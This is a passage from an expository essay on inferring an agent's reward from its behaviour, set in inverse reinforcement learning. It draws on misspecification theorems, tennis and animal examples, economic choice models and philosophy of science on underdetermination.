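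Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database and makes the opposite assumption. He is interested in how much risk a server takes, not in where he aims. A cautious serve is more likely to land in, but also more likely to lead to a rally. Dupuy assumes that players choose perfectly, given what they want, and that they may care how they win. In his model, a server maximises

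P(win) + k × P(win in a rally)

where k is the extra value of winning a point in a rally instead of with the serve alone. He estimated a positive k for 119 of 151 players, and it was statistically significant for 76 of them. Without this preference, he calculates, players would win 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their serve, and their expected prize money at a Grand Slam tournament would rise by about $33,000.

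A hypothetical second serve shows how easily a mistaken belief could explain a choice attributed to k. A cautious serve has a 95 per cent chance of landing in and wins 52 per cent of points when it does, so it wins 49.4 per cent overall. A bold serve has an 88 per cent chance of landing in and wins 58 per cent of points when it does, or 51.0 per cent overall. Suppose the server would win 40 per cent of points in a rally with the cautious serve and 34 per cent with the bold one. He will prefer the cautious serve if k is above 0.27. He will also prefer it if k is zero and he thinks the bold serve lands in less than 85 per cent of the time.

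Dupuy supports his reading with evidence other than the choices themselves. Players often say that they want to enjoy themselves on court, and top players spend about 90 per cent of their training time on rallies, although servers win about 45 per cent of their points on unreturned serves. But rallies may need more practice than serves, or players may underestimate how much the serve matters, which would be another mistaken belief.

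### Asking people what they expect

In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski described the general problem that the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists had usually dealt with this by assuming what people expect. Manski proposed measuring those expectations by asking people for probabilities. Surveys had already begun to ask workers, for example, for the percentage chance that they would lose their job in the next year. An analyst can use these answers in her model instead of assuming rational expectations, and then infer preferences from the choices.

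Measuring beliefs separately would help wherever a belief and a want both enter the calculation. In the two-place world, the choices revealed only the product of the discount factor and the animal's confidence in the trip, so a separate measure of confidence would give the discount factor as well. In tennis, an interviewer could ask a player before a match how many points in 100 he expects to win when he serves to each side. If he says 66 for both, and the true figures are 68 and 64, he has a mistaken belief. If he gives the true figures and still serves equally often to both sides, he must want something besides winning the point, or be thinking of later points.

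A player's answers would have to be very accurate to settle this case, because the two explanations differ by only 2 points in 100 on each side. People often round probabilities to the nearest 5 or 10, so a player who says "about 65" for both sides could hold either set of beliefs. He may also act on expectations that he can't put into numbers. Still, an interview could easily detect an error as large as the one the whole-game model attributes to Nadal against Federer.

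## General results on how far a wrong assumption moves the reward

The tennis studies disagreed about what servers believe and want, but both assumed that a server tries to get what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop even that assumption. They consider an observer who knows an agent's policy perfectly but nothing about the behavioural model, the rule that turns the agent's reward into its policy.

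### A blackbird that hates berries

Suppose the blackbird always flies to the hedge. Perhaps it likes berries and chooses well. Or perhaps it hates berries and always does what is worst for it. If a behavioural model p turns the reward R into the observed policy, we can define an opposite model, −p, that treats every reward as its negative. The two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R)

The bird that hates berries therefore makes the same choices in every garden as the bird that likes them, so we can't tell them apart by moving the hedge. Amin and Singh could use experiments to distinguish between many rewards that explained the same behaviour equally well, but only because they assumed that the agent chooses well.

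Armstrong and Mindermann describe three more accounts that fit any policy:

- The bird has no preferences and would fly to the hedge whatever its reward was.
- The bird is fully rational, and its reward is 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.
- The bird is fully anti-rational, and its reward is −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.

The rational version resembles the trivial solution in the two-place world, which also only restated the policy. Every possible reward fits, because we can pair it with a model that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Someone who wanted to help the bird therefore couldn't tell from its policy what its reward is. If she had to press one of two buttons, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the bird, the wrong button could leave it 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst-case average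 loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right account

Most people would reject these accounts as far-fetched, and a natural justification is that we should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

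The proof compares every account with the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the bird's policy is 10,000 bits long. Adding a short instruction to apply the model to the reward turns any account that fits into a program for the policy. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no account that fits can be shorter than 9,900 bits. But we can build each of the three accounts above by adding a short instruction to the policy, such as "ignore the reward and do this". If that takes another 100 bits, the account is 10,100 bits long, which is within 200 bits of the simplest possible. The same reasoning applies to the bird that hates berries, whose account needs only two extra minus signs.

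The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which these instructions are short. In a specially designed language, the account we want could have the shortest program. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

The proof also allows small differences in length, which can matter. The usual simplicity prior halves an account's probability for each extra bit, so a gap of 10 bits makes the shorter account about 1,000 times as probable as the longer one. If the blackbird does maximise berries, the shortest program for its policy may well work by maximising berries. The three degenerate accounts would then be slightly longer than the true one, and the prior would favour the true one. It still might not rule out the account in which the bird hates berries, since "choose the lowest cost" is about as short as "choose the highest reward".

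Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, for people, the intended account is much longer than the policy, because it has to specify how biased each decision is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their wants would have to specify the size of this effect for each good. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. These arguments are reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim only as a conjecture.

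They conclude that an analyst needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward or the behavioural model that can't be learned by observing behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### How far apart are two rewards?

In practice, the behavioural model an analyst assumes is usually somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong the inferred reward can then be. This requires a measure of the distance between two rewards. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not what the agent wants. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for berries, on the other hand, are almost equal, but an agent with the first wants berries and an agent with the second wants to avoid them.

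Skalse and Abate instead compare how two rewards rank all possible policies in a given environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, if the chance of berries is 0.8, rewards of 2 for berries and 0 for a stripped hedge average 1.6, as do rewards of 1 for berries and 4 for a stripped hedge.

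The distance measure, STARC, removes these differences before comparing the rewards. It replaces each reward with the smallest one that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, scales the result to a length of 1, and takes half the distance between the two. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 from every reward that doesn't, so an analyst whose error is 0.5 has done no better on this measure than one who concluded that the agent has no preferences. The measure is useful because a small distance limits how much the agent could lose in that environment if someone pursued the inferred reward on its behalf.

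### Which errors each model tolerates

The answer depends on whether the analyst needs the full ranking of policies or only the best ones. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these results for three common behavioural models:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | None | None |
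| Softmax choice by an agent that ignores its own noise when it plans | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise scale only |
| Softmax choice by an agent that allows for its own noise | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise scale only |

The middle row allows for some error in the analyst's assumptions. Suppose a bird takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random. An analyst who assumes softmax choice will misjudge the strength of its preferences but still identify the best action in each place. A wrong noise scale does not change the ranking because it only multiplies the rewards, as in the two-place world.

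All of these tolerances hold only if the analyst has the right discount factor and transition dynamics, and only in the environment where the agent was observed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that in a new environment, none of these models can guarantee that the inferred reward gives the right optimal policies, even if the model is correct.

### A bonus that cancels at 0.9 but not at 0.89

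Skalse and Abate prove that if a behavioural model is unaffected by potential shaping, any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward. The only exception is when actions do not affect what happens next. All three models in the table are unaffected by potential shaping.

They explain the result with a world of three places, to which we add numbers here. An animal at its nest can go straight to its burrow or stop at a pond on the way. Stopping at the pond has a reward of 1 and nothing else is rewarded, so the animal stops. A second reward function adds a penalty of 180 for setting off for the pond and a bonus of 200 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is worth 180 when the animal sets off, so it cancels the penalty. An analyst who assumes 0.9 will find that the two reward functions fit the animal's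 choices equally well.

If the discount factor is really 0.89, the bonus is worth only 178 at departure. Under the second reward, the route past the pond is then worth −1, so the animal should go straight home. The two rewards that the analyst couldn't tell apart therefore lead to opposite choices, and her inferred reward can't be close to both.

Small errors in the transition dynamics have the same effect. Suppose the reward is 102 for berries and −400 for a stripped hedge. If the chance of berries is 0.8, the average reward is 1.6, as before, but if the chance is 0.79, the average falls to −3.42 and the hedge becomes a place to avoid.

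Both of these worst cases need huge rewards that almost cancel, and the smaller the error in the assumption, the larger these rewards have to be. No biologist would believe that a blackbird dislikes a stripped hedge 400 times as much as it likes worms. A reward much nearer the truth also always fits the behaviour. As in the ventilator example, an analyst who assumes γ′ instead of γ can reproduce every choice by adding (γ − γ′)V(s) to the reward for reaching each state. If rewards are never larger than 1 and γ is 0.9, V is at most 10 (ignoring noise), so assuming 0.89 shifts this reward by at most 0.1. The same error of 0.01 can shift it by as much as 1 for a more patient agent, whose γ is 0.99 when the analyst assumes 0.98.

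The choices fit the extreme rewards as well as the nearby one, so the analyst has to exclude the extreme ones herself by restricting what the reward can depend on or how large it can be. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which only one kind of move can carry a reward, so a wrong discount factor can't change which policies are best. In the two-place world, an analyst who allows a reward only at B may put it at 3.15 or 15.5, depending on the discount factor, but she'll conclude in both cases that the animal should go to B. If the animal actually dislikes A, though, her restriction excludes the true reward.

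### Nearly indifferent animals

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the policy, such as those from a limited number of observations. They prove that under any behavioural model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, a small error in the policy does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, unless the analyst restricts the rewards.

The simplest example is an animal that goes left 50.1 per cent of the time because it slightly prefers left. If an analyst records 49.9 per cent instead, she'll infer that it slightly prefers right, which is the largest possible error under STARC. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist of a tiny preference plus a lot of shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

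This error is less serious than it sounds, because STARC measures a loss relative to the most the agent could lose in that environment, and a nearly indifferent animal can't lose much, at least relative to the noise in its choices. The error would matter more if the analyst used the inferred preference to predict behaviour in another environment where more depended on it.

### When the error stays in proportion

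Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they too begin with a negative result. For any assumed model and any set of observations in a world with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the analyst gets badly wrong. This person behaves oddly at exactly the actions the analyst happened to observe, which they note is unlikely in practice.

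They then prove that, under two conditions, the error can't get out of hand. Let θ* be the numbers that define the true reward, θ̃ the numbers that the analyst infers, π* the agent's real policy and π̃ the policy that the assumed model predicts for the true reward. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(π* ‖ π̃)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was also the penalty for steering in the worm model. The bound applies to the squared error, so the model's divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error.

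One condition is that a single reward fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward numbers, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with ice cream. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues also show that the condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

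The size of c also matters. It is small for an agent that almost always does the same thing, so an analyst should expect larger errors for such an agent. For example, with softmax choice between two actions and a noise scale of 1, the inferred difference in value is the log odds. Mistaking a choice probability of 50 per cent for 50.9 per cent changes this difference by only 0.04, but mistaking 99 per cent for 99.9 per cent changes it by 2.3.

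Strong log-concavity also rules out potential shaping. If two of the permitted rewards produced the same policy, the condition would make every action more probable under the reward halfway between them, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1. The condition therefore excludes the ties that Skalse and Abate use in their proofs, which makes the hopeful result possible. Hong and colleagues regard ties as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases more than one reward ties for the best fit to the data, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

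For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error, but the constant can be very large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6. The divergence between an agent that splits its choices 80:20 and one that splits them 50:50 is only 0.19. So the bound supports the claim that better models give better rewards, but it gives little information about how good a particular inferred reward is.

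Their experiments are more informative about typical errors. In three grid worlds, a simulated agent could head for a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer reward of 1, and its moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk and others were too short-sighted. An analyst who assumed noisy but otherwise optimal behaviour made larger errors about the goal's value as the agents became more biased, but the errors did not jump suddenly.

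The team also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a policy to imitate them and tried to infer the pad's position from the policy's behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the inferred position became more accurate. Some improvement was inevitable, since the most accurate model was the policy that had generated the data, but the error did not have to fall as smoothly as it did. In all of these tests, the analyst inferred only one number, so different answers were unlikely to explain the behaviour equally well.

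*Human irrationality* (2021) compares several kinds of simulated irrationality and finds that assuming the wrong kind harms reward inference far more than the irrationality itself does. In one example, an agent looks at most four steps ahead and takes a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An analyst who assumes noisy optimisation infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

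### Watching the same animal at two discount factors

An analyst can also collect more data to choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent has the same reward and makes softmax choices under two known discount factors, its choices can determine that reward up to a constant.

For example, in the two-place world, an animal with a discount factor of 0.9 goes from A to B 80 per cent of the time. Attraction to B, aversion to A and the trivial solution all fit this behaviour. If we could lower the animal's discount factor to 0.5, it would go from A to B 72 per cent of the time under attraction to B, 81 per cent under aversion to A, and 80 per cent under the trivial solution.

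We can derive these readings without thinking of them in advance. The reward-recovery identity gives each reward in terms of the choices and the values, so two discount factors give two expressions for the same reward. Setting them equal gives three equations, one each for staying, going and returning. The four unknowns are the values of A and B under each discount factor, so the equations determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. If the animal goes 71.9 per cent of the time when the discount factor is 0.5, the reward for being at B is 3.15 more than the reward for staying at A, and the reward for setting off is no more than the reward for staying.

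An experimenter might lower the discount factor by ending sessions at random. If each step has a 4 in 9 chance of being the last, an animal with a discount factor of 0.9 should plan as if the factor were 0.5. This works only if the animal has learned the risk and doesn't mind the session ending.

The method requires the analyst to know both discount factors, whereas the bus-retirement example used a restriction on the reward to find the discount factor. If the second discount factor is really 0.6, the animal goes about 74 per cent of the time. An analyst who still assumes 0.5 will conclude that B is worth about 2.7 more than staying at A and that the animal gets a reward of 0.4 from setting off. This apparent liking for travel comes only from her wrong assumption, yet her model still fits both sets of choices perfectly.

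Observing an agent in different environments can help identify its rewards, as different discount factors can. In the 100-place maze, one environment gave 300 numbers for 400 unknown rewards, and a second would bring the total to 600. The environments have to differ enough for the new numbers to add information, and the agent's rewards have to be the same in both. Adding new places helps less because each has its own unknown rewards, like the stopping place on the way to B.

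### Learning how an agent chooses

An analyst could try to learn a behavioural model instead of assuming one. If she knows the reward in some cases, she can observe how the agent acts on it and use that to infer the reward in other cases. In the two-place world, suppose she knows that one kind of food at B is worth 3.15 to the animal and sees it go there 72 per cent of the time. She can work out that its discount factor is about 0.5. If she then puts an unfamiliar food at B and the animal goes there 80 per cent of the time, she'll infer that this food is worth 4.38. If she had assumed a discount factor of 0.9, she would have inferred a value of 3.15.

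Known rewards can also rule out the explanation that the blackbird hates berries and always does what is worst for itself. If we already know that the bird likes berries, this model of its choices predicts that it will avoid the hedge.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Hong and colleagues write that the approach used demonstrations from similar tasks, and that Shah's team struggled to make it work without prior knowledge of the biases.

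Even with perfect data, the analyst has to assume that the agent turns rewards into behaviour the same way in cases where the analyst knows the reward and cases where she doesn't. An agent that chose well in the known cases and perversely in all the others would fit her data just as well. Such an agent is far-fetched, but milder failures of this assumption are plausible. In Blanchard and Hayden's experiment, a monkey's discount rate in the choice task didn't predict how long it would stay in a patch on the same day, so a model learned from one task would have misled an analyst about the other.

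## Whether the assumptions can be checked independently of the reward

An analyst needs some reason to trust her assumptions that doesn't come from the behaviour she is trying to explain. The analysts of the worms, mice, buses, monkeys and tennis players had very different amounts of such evidence:

| Case | Decisive assumption | How the analysts fixed it | Support apart from the fit | What changed when it varied |
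|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worms: senses | The worm uses the rate of change of temperature | Compared predictions with and without it | Recordings from the AFD neuron, and the effects of killing it | With temperature alone, the map can't show directed migration |
| Worms: idle movement | An idle worm keeps its course, with Gaussian noise | Chose the form, then set the noise by held-out fit | None so far, though tracks from plates without a gradient could help | A twofold error in the chance of reaching a state can move its reward by 0.69 |
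| Mice in the labyrinth | Rewards change, and the mouse remembers little | Mostly by held-out fit | The port's 90-second rule, but nothing about the mouse's memory | Water and home stayed rewarding, but the reason for leaving the port changed |
| Bus engines | Zurcher cares about the future almost as much as the present | Set the discount factor to 0.9999, then to 0 | Zurcher's own account of his costs | The rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles went from $3.75 to $126 |
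| Monkeys waiting for juice | The monkey understands the pause after the juice | Took it for granted in the usual analysis | Evidence against it: showing the pause reduced discounting | Discount rates fell from 0.22–0.48 to 0.04–0.11 per second |
| Tennis servers | The server wants only to win the game | Took it from the rules | The rules and the prize money | Mistaken beliefs gave way to a liking for rallies |

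In the bus garage and the juice experiments, the assumption changed an estimate several-fold, and a fairly easy check showed which end of the range was more believable. Rust asked Zurcher about his costs, and the monkeys' experimenters added a bar to the screen. Refitting a model is a weaker check. When Rust changed the discount factor and reran the calculation, he learned how much his answer depended on that factor, but much less about whether Zurcher was patient.

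In the labyrinth and tennis studies, the kind of explanation the analysts reached depended on what they assumed. Under different assumptions, they could conclude that a mouse gets tired or that it likes leaving the port, and that a server misjudges his serves or that he enjoys rallies.

### Keeping any reward by adjusting the rest

Each of these checks relies on a further assumption. Zurcher's account is evidence against a discount factor of 0 only if he knew what his buses cost to run. The bar on the screen shows that the monkeys had misread the pause only if the bar didn't also change how they felt about waiting. Someone who accepts Quine's view of belief as a web will expect every check to need further assumptions, and may conclude that attributing a reward is partly a matter of convention.

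Henri Poincaré described a similar problem in physics in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). He imagined a world inside a sphere that gets colder towards its edge, where everything shrinks as it cools. People walking outwards would shrink, so they would never reach the edge, and their measurements would suggest an infinite space with a non-Euclidean geometry. They could say that their space is curved and their rulers are rigid, or that space is flat and the rulers shrink. Poincaré thought that no experiment could force them to choose, and that they would pick the more convenient description.

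The unit and zero point of a reward are conventional in this way. A conventionalist can say the same of the difference between liking B and disliking A. As long as the two-place world does not change, an animal that likes B and an animal that dislikes A make identical choices, so perhaps there is no fact about which of these it is. The analyst would then choose a description by convention, as a surveyor chooses sea level as the zero for heights.

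But moving the surveyor's zero never changes a forecast, whereas setting the wrong reward to zero can. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, simulate a firm that decides in each period whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost in each period that it continues, and it gets a scrap value when it leaves. Its choices don't determine all three, so economists usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Both versions fit the firm's choices perfectly:

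| | True figures | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| With a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The three sets of figures differ only by potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.95, setting the scrap value to zero is like lending the firm 9.5 when it enters, charging it 0.5 in interest each period, and taking back 10 when it leaves. A flat subsidy of 0.9 is the same amount under all three sets, so they all give the same forecast. A subsidy of ten per cent of the entry cost, however, is 0.9 under the true figures but 11.35 if the fixed cost is set to zero. If the scrap value is set to zero instead, the entry cost is negative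 and the subsidy becomes a tax of 0.05.

A conventionalist could still defend a fixed cost of zero after the percentage subsidy had fallen short of expectations. She could suppose, for example, that firms didn't believe the government would pay. But this is a new claim about firms that researchers could check.

### Adjustments need reasons

Adolf Grünbaum argued in "The Duhemian Argument" (1960) that nobody had shown that a suitable adjustment always exists. We can trivially keep any hypothesis if we may change anything, including the meanings of our words, but logic doesn't guarantee that an adjustment exists if it has to be a substantive claim about the world. Quine wrote to Grünbaum in 1962 that the thesis, as he himself had used it, was probably trivial.

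Armstrong and Mindermann showed how to pair any reward with a rule of choice that produces the observed behaviour. This guarantee gives Grünbaum's objection less force here than in physics, and the remaining question is whether an adjustment is reasonable. For example, the assumption that a bird would fly to the hedge whatever its reward fits every record of it doing so, but biologists have no reason to believe it.

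In "Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination" (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave reasons to think that ties between hypotheses are often temporary. What a hypothesis predicts depends on which auxiliary assumptions we accept and what we can observe, and both change over time. Moving the hedge further away couldn't distinguish the blackbird that values berries at 2 with a discount factor of 0.9 from the one that values them at 5 with a discount factor of 0.73. But the birds would behave differently if the gardener left the hedge three moves away and picked enough berries to lower the chance of finding any from 0.8 to 0.5. The trip would then be worth 0.81 to the first bird, which would switch to worms, and 1.33 to the second, which wouldn't. The test works if both birds learn the new chance.

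Rawat and Rust describe another example, a simulated four-legged "ant" robot whose controllers learned to walk from demonstrations. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a controller trained by imitation failed completely, while one trained with a method that tries to separate the reward from the dynamics developed a crawling gait. The experimenters couldn't have told from the demonstrations, which used all four legs, how well either controller would work with two disabled.

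Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a hypothesis even if the hypothesis doesn't imply that evidence. For example, the theory of continental drift implies that regions once had different climates and that their old rocks are magnetized in a different direction from their new ones. Magnetic readings support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, although the climate claim alone implies nothing about magnetism.

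Farmland prices can also indirectly support a claim about farmers' rewards. In 2013, Paul Scott modelled how American field owners decide whether to plant crops. He had little evidence about some of the costs of switching a field from one use to another, so he set them to zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and colleagues later treated a field's resale price as a measure of its value to the owner. This gave them information about the value of each state, V(s), which is needed to recover a reward but isn't revealed by choices. They could then test the assumption that the switching costs Scott had set to zero were in fact zero, and the data rejected it.

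The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response of planting to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted that a fertiliser tax would have effects in opposite directions. Using prices this way requires assumptions about how land markets work, but economists can examine those assumptions without first knowing the cost of converting pasture to corn.

In "Testability" (1999) and later work on the argument from design, Elliott Sober argues that, as a general rule, auxiliary assumptions need support that doesn't presuppose the hypothesis under test. His example is the claim that an intelligent designer made the vertebrate eye. This claim predicts an eye like ours only if we add assumptions about the designer's goals and abilities. We can't support those assumptions by presuming that the designer made the eye and then inferring from the eye what the designer wanted.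 Someone who infers a watchmaker from a watch has better support for such assumptions, because we already know a good deal about what watchmakers want and can do.

He also rules out support for the assumptions that comes from the observation itself. Suppose we see a blackbird eat berries. We then know that either it doesn't hate berries or it eats them. If we add that assumption to the hypothesis that the bird hates berries, it follows that the bird eats them, so the hypothesis has "predicted" what we saw.

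Inverse reinforcement learning also infers goals and abilities from their results. A vet could check the blackbird's damaged wing without knowing what the bird likes to eat, so her report would meet Sober's standard. The AFD recordings, the land prices and people's own reports of what they expect also meet it. A discount factor chosen because it best predicts the animal's choices doesn't meet it if those predictions depend on the reward the analyst is inferring.

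Sober's rule also makes the endless chain of assumptions less worrying. To rely on Zurcher's account of his costs, we must trust his memory and honesty, but our reasons for trusting them don't involve his discount factor. Those reasons could be mistaken, but they are useful because they don't weaken each time we change our minds about what he wanted.

### Dividing the blame

Bayesians can calculate how much less confident to be in each assumption when a prediction fails. Jon Dorling showed how in "Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem" (1979). In one of his examples, from the nineteenth century, Newton's theory gave the wrong figure for the Moon's acceleration if astronomers assumed that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. He also judged that the observed figure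 would be very surprising if Newton's theory was wrong and tidal friction didn't matter, since no rival theory predicted it. The calculation left the theory's probability at about 0.9 and lowered the assumption's to 0.003.

In the garden, let H be the hypothesis that berries are worth twice as much as worms to the bird, and A the assumption that the bird knows how full the hedge is. The analyst treats H and A as independent, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The bird then ignores a full hedge all week. This can't happen if H and A are both true. If A is false, it has a probability of 0.5, because a bird that is wrong about the hedge might well stay away. If A is true but H is false, the probability is 0.1, because the bird would still visit the hedge at most other values for berries.

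| H | A | Before | Probability of the data | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.35 |
| False | True | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.42 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.23 |

Each number in the last column is the product divided by 0.086, the sum of the products. H falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. A falls further, from 0.9 to about 0.42, even though the analyst trusted it more to begin with, because the week's behaviour is five times as probable if the bird is mistaken as it is if the bird is well informed and has different tastes.

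The conclusion depends heavily on the priors. If the analyst had started with 0.9 for H and 0.6 for A, the same week of observations would have lowered H to 0.87 and A to 0.03.

Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation in "The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses" (2001). He separated the effect on the reward hypothesis, H, of ruling out H and the auxiliary, A, together from any other effect the data have on H. The first effect depends only on the priors. To calculate it, we remove the case in which both are true and rescale the remaining probabilities. The probability of H falls to 0.06/0.46, or 0.13, and that of A to 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, so H loses much more probability than A. In general, the more we trust the auxiliary, the more probability the main hypothesis loses.

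Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. It agrees with the full calculation for H only if the data are just as probable when H is true and A is false as they are when H is false. In the garden example, those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.14. Strevens defended his approach in a later paper. Still, the simplification is risky for reward inference, because a false belief and an unusual taste often lead to different behaviour.

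An independent check can also change the probabilities in the full calculation considerably. Suppose a camera records whether the bird has perched on the shed roof, within sight of the hedge. It will show a recent visit 90 per cent of the time if the bird knows how full the hedge is, and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the camera shows a visit, A rises to 0.76 and H falls to 0.14. If it shows none, A falls to 0.08 and H rises to 0.55. The camera provides no direct evidence of what the bird likes to eat, but the probability that berries are worth twice as much as worms is about four times as high when it shows no visit as when it shows one.

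If two combinations of reward and auxiliary assumptions make the same predictions, Bayesian updating leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however many observations are made.

### What holds under every admissible assumption

An analyst who doesn't trust her priors can report only the conclusions, including some forecasts, that hold for every combination of reward and auxiliaries she is prepared to accept. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed which forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour when the dynamics, discount factor and noise are known. These include the effect of adding a known amount to a reward and the effect on the agent's choices of taking an option away. Forecasts of the effect of new dynamics generally differ between rewards that fit, unless the analyst also knows something about the form of the reward.

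In the two-place world, suppose the animal gets a bonus known to be worth 1 each time it sets off for B. With a discount factor of 0.9, attraction to B, aversion to A and the trivial solution all predict that it will go to B 88 per cent of the time. They also agree if the discount factor is 0.1, when they all predict 91 per cent. When B was moved one step further away in the earlier example, their predictions ranged from 52 to 80 per cent.

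When forecasts differ, the analyst can report the highest and the lowest, which economists call partial identification. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute these limits without first settling on one reward. A program searches for the largest and smallest values the forecast can take under any reward that fits the choices and satisfies the analyst's restrictions.

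They illustrate this with another simulated firm, which receives a subsidy of 20 per cent of its entry cost. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions above it and adds more:

| Assumptions | Change in share of time active (percentage points) | Change in the firm's value |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out earns nothing, costs aren't negative, and profits before fixed costs are known | −12.4 to 0 | 0 to 1.82 |
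| Profits are no lower when demand is high, and entry costs at least one period's profit but no more than a lifetime's | −12.4 to −3.4 | 0.45 to 1.82 |
| The scrap value is the same whatever the demand | −12.4 to −4.2 | 0.64 to 1.82 |
| True answer | −6.4 | 0.95 |

The subsidy makes the firm spend less time in the market, because a firm that can return cheaply is quicker to leave. The mildest assumptions imply that the subsidy won't increase this time, and the next set implies that the subsidy will reduce it. The first two sets together also rule out the usual convention of a zero scrap value, even though it fits the firm's choices perfectly.

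Kalouptsidi and colleagues then re-examined a 2007 comparison of three export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which had found that payments tied to export revenue gave the best return and help with the cost of entry gave the worst. That ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if the scrap value doesn't vary with the firm's circumstances. Without this restriction, help with entry could do best. Kalouptsidi had found in 2014 that scrap values vary dramatically, at least in shipping. An economist advising on export subsidies should therefore find out what firms recover when they stop exporting.

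A biologist could report rewards in the same way. If she allows a reward only at B and thinks the discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.9, she can report that B is worth between 3.15 and 4.38 and that the animal will make the longer trip 60 to 66 per cent of the time. If she also allows that the animal may simply dislike A rather than value B, the upper limit on that percentage rises to 80.

These ranges can be misleading if the analyst's list leaves out the truth. Even the 2026 method normally treats the discount factor and the noise distribution as known, although the paper discusses how to relax this and the practical difficulties. But if the analyst sets no limit on the size or form of rewards, she admits the huge, almost cancelling rewards of the misspecification theorems, and her range may be too wide to be useful. She still needs evidence from outside the choices to decide what to admit.

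### Checking a reward against dopamine

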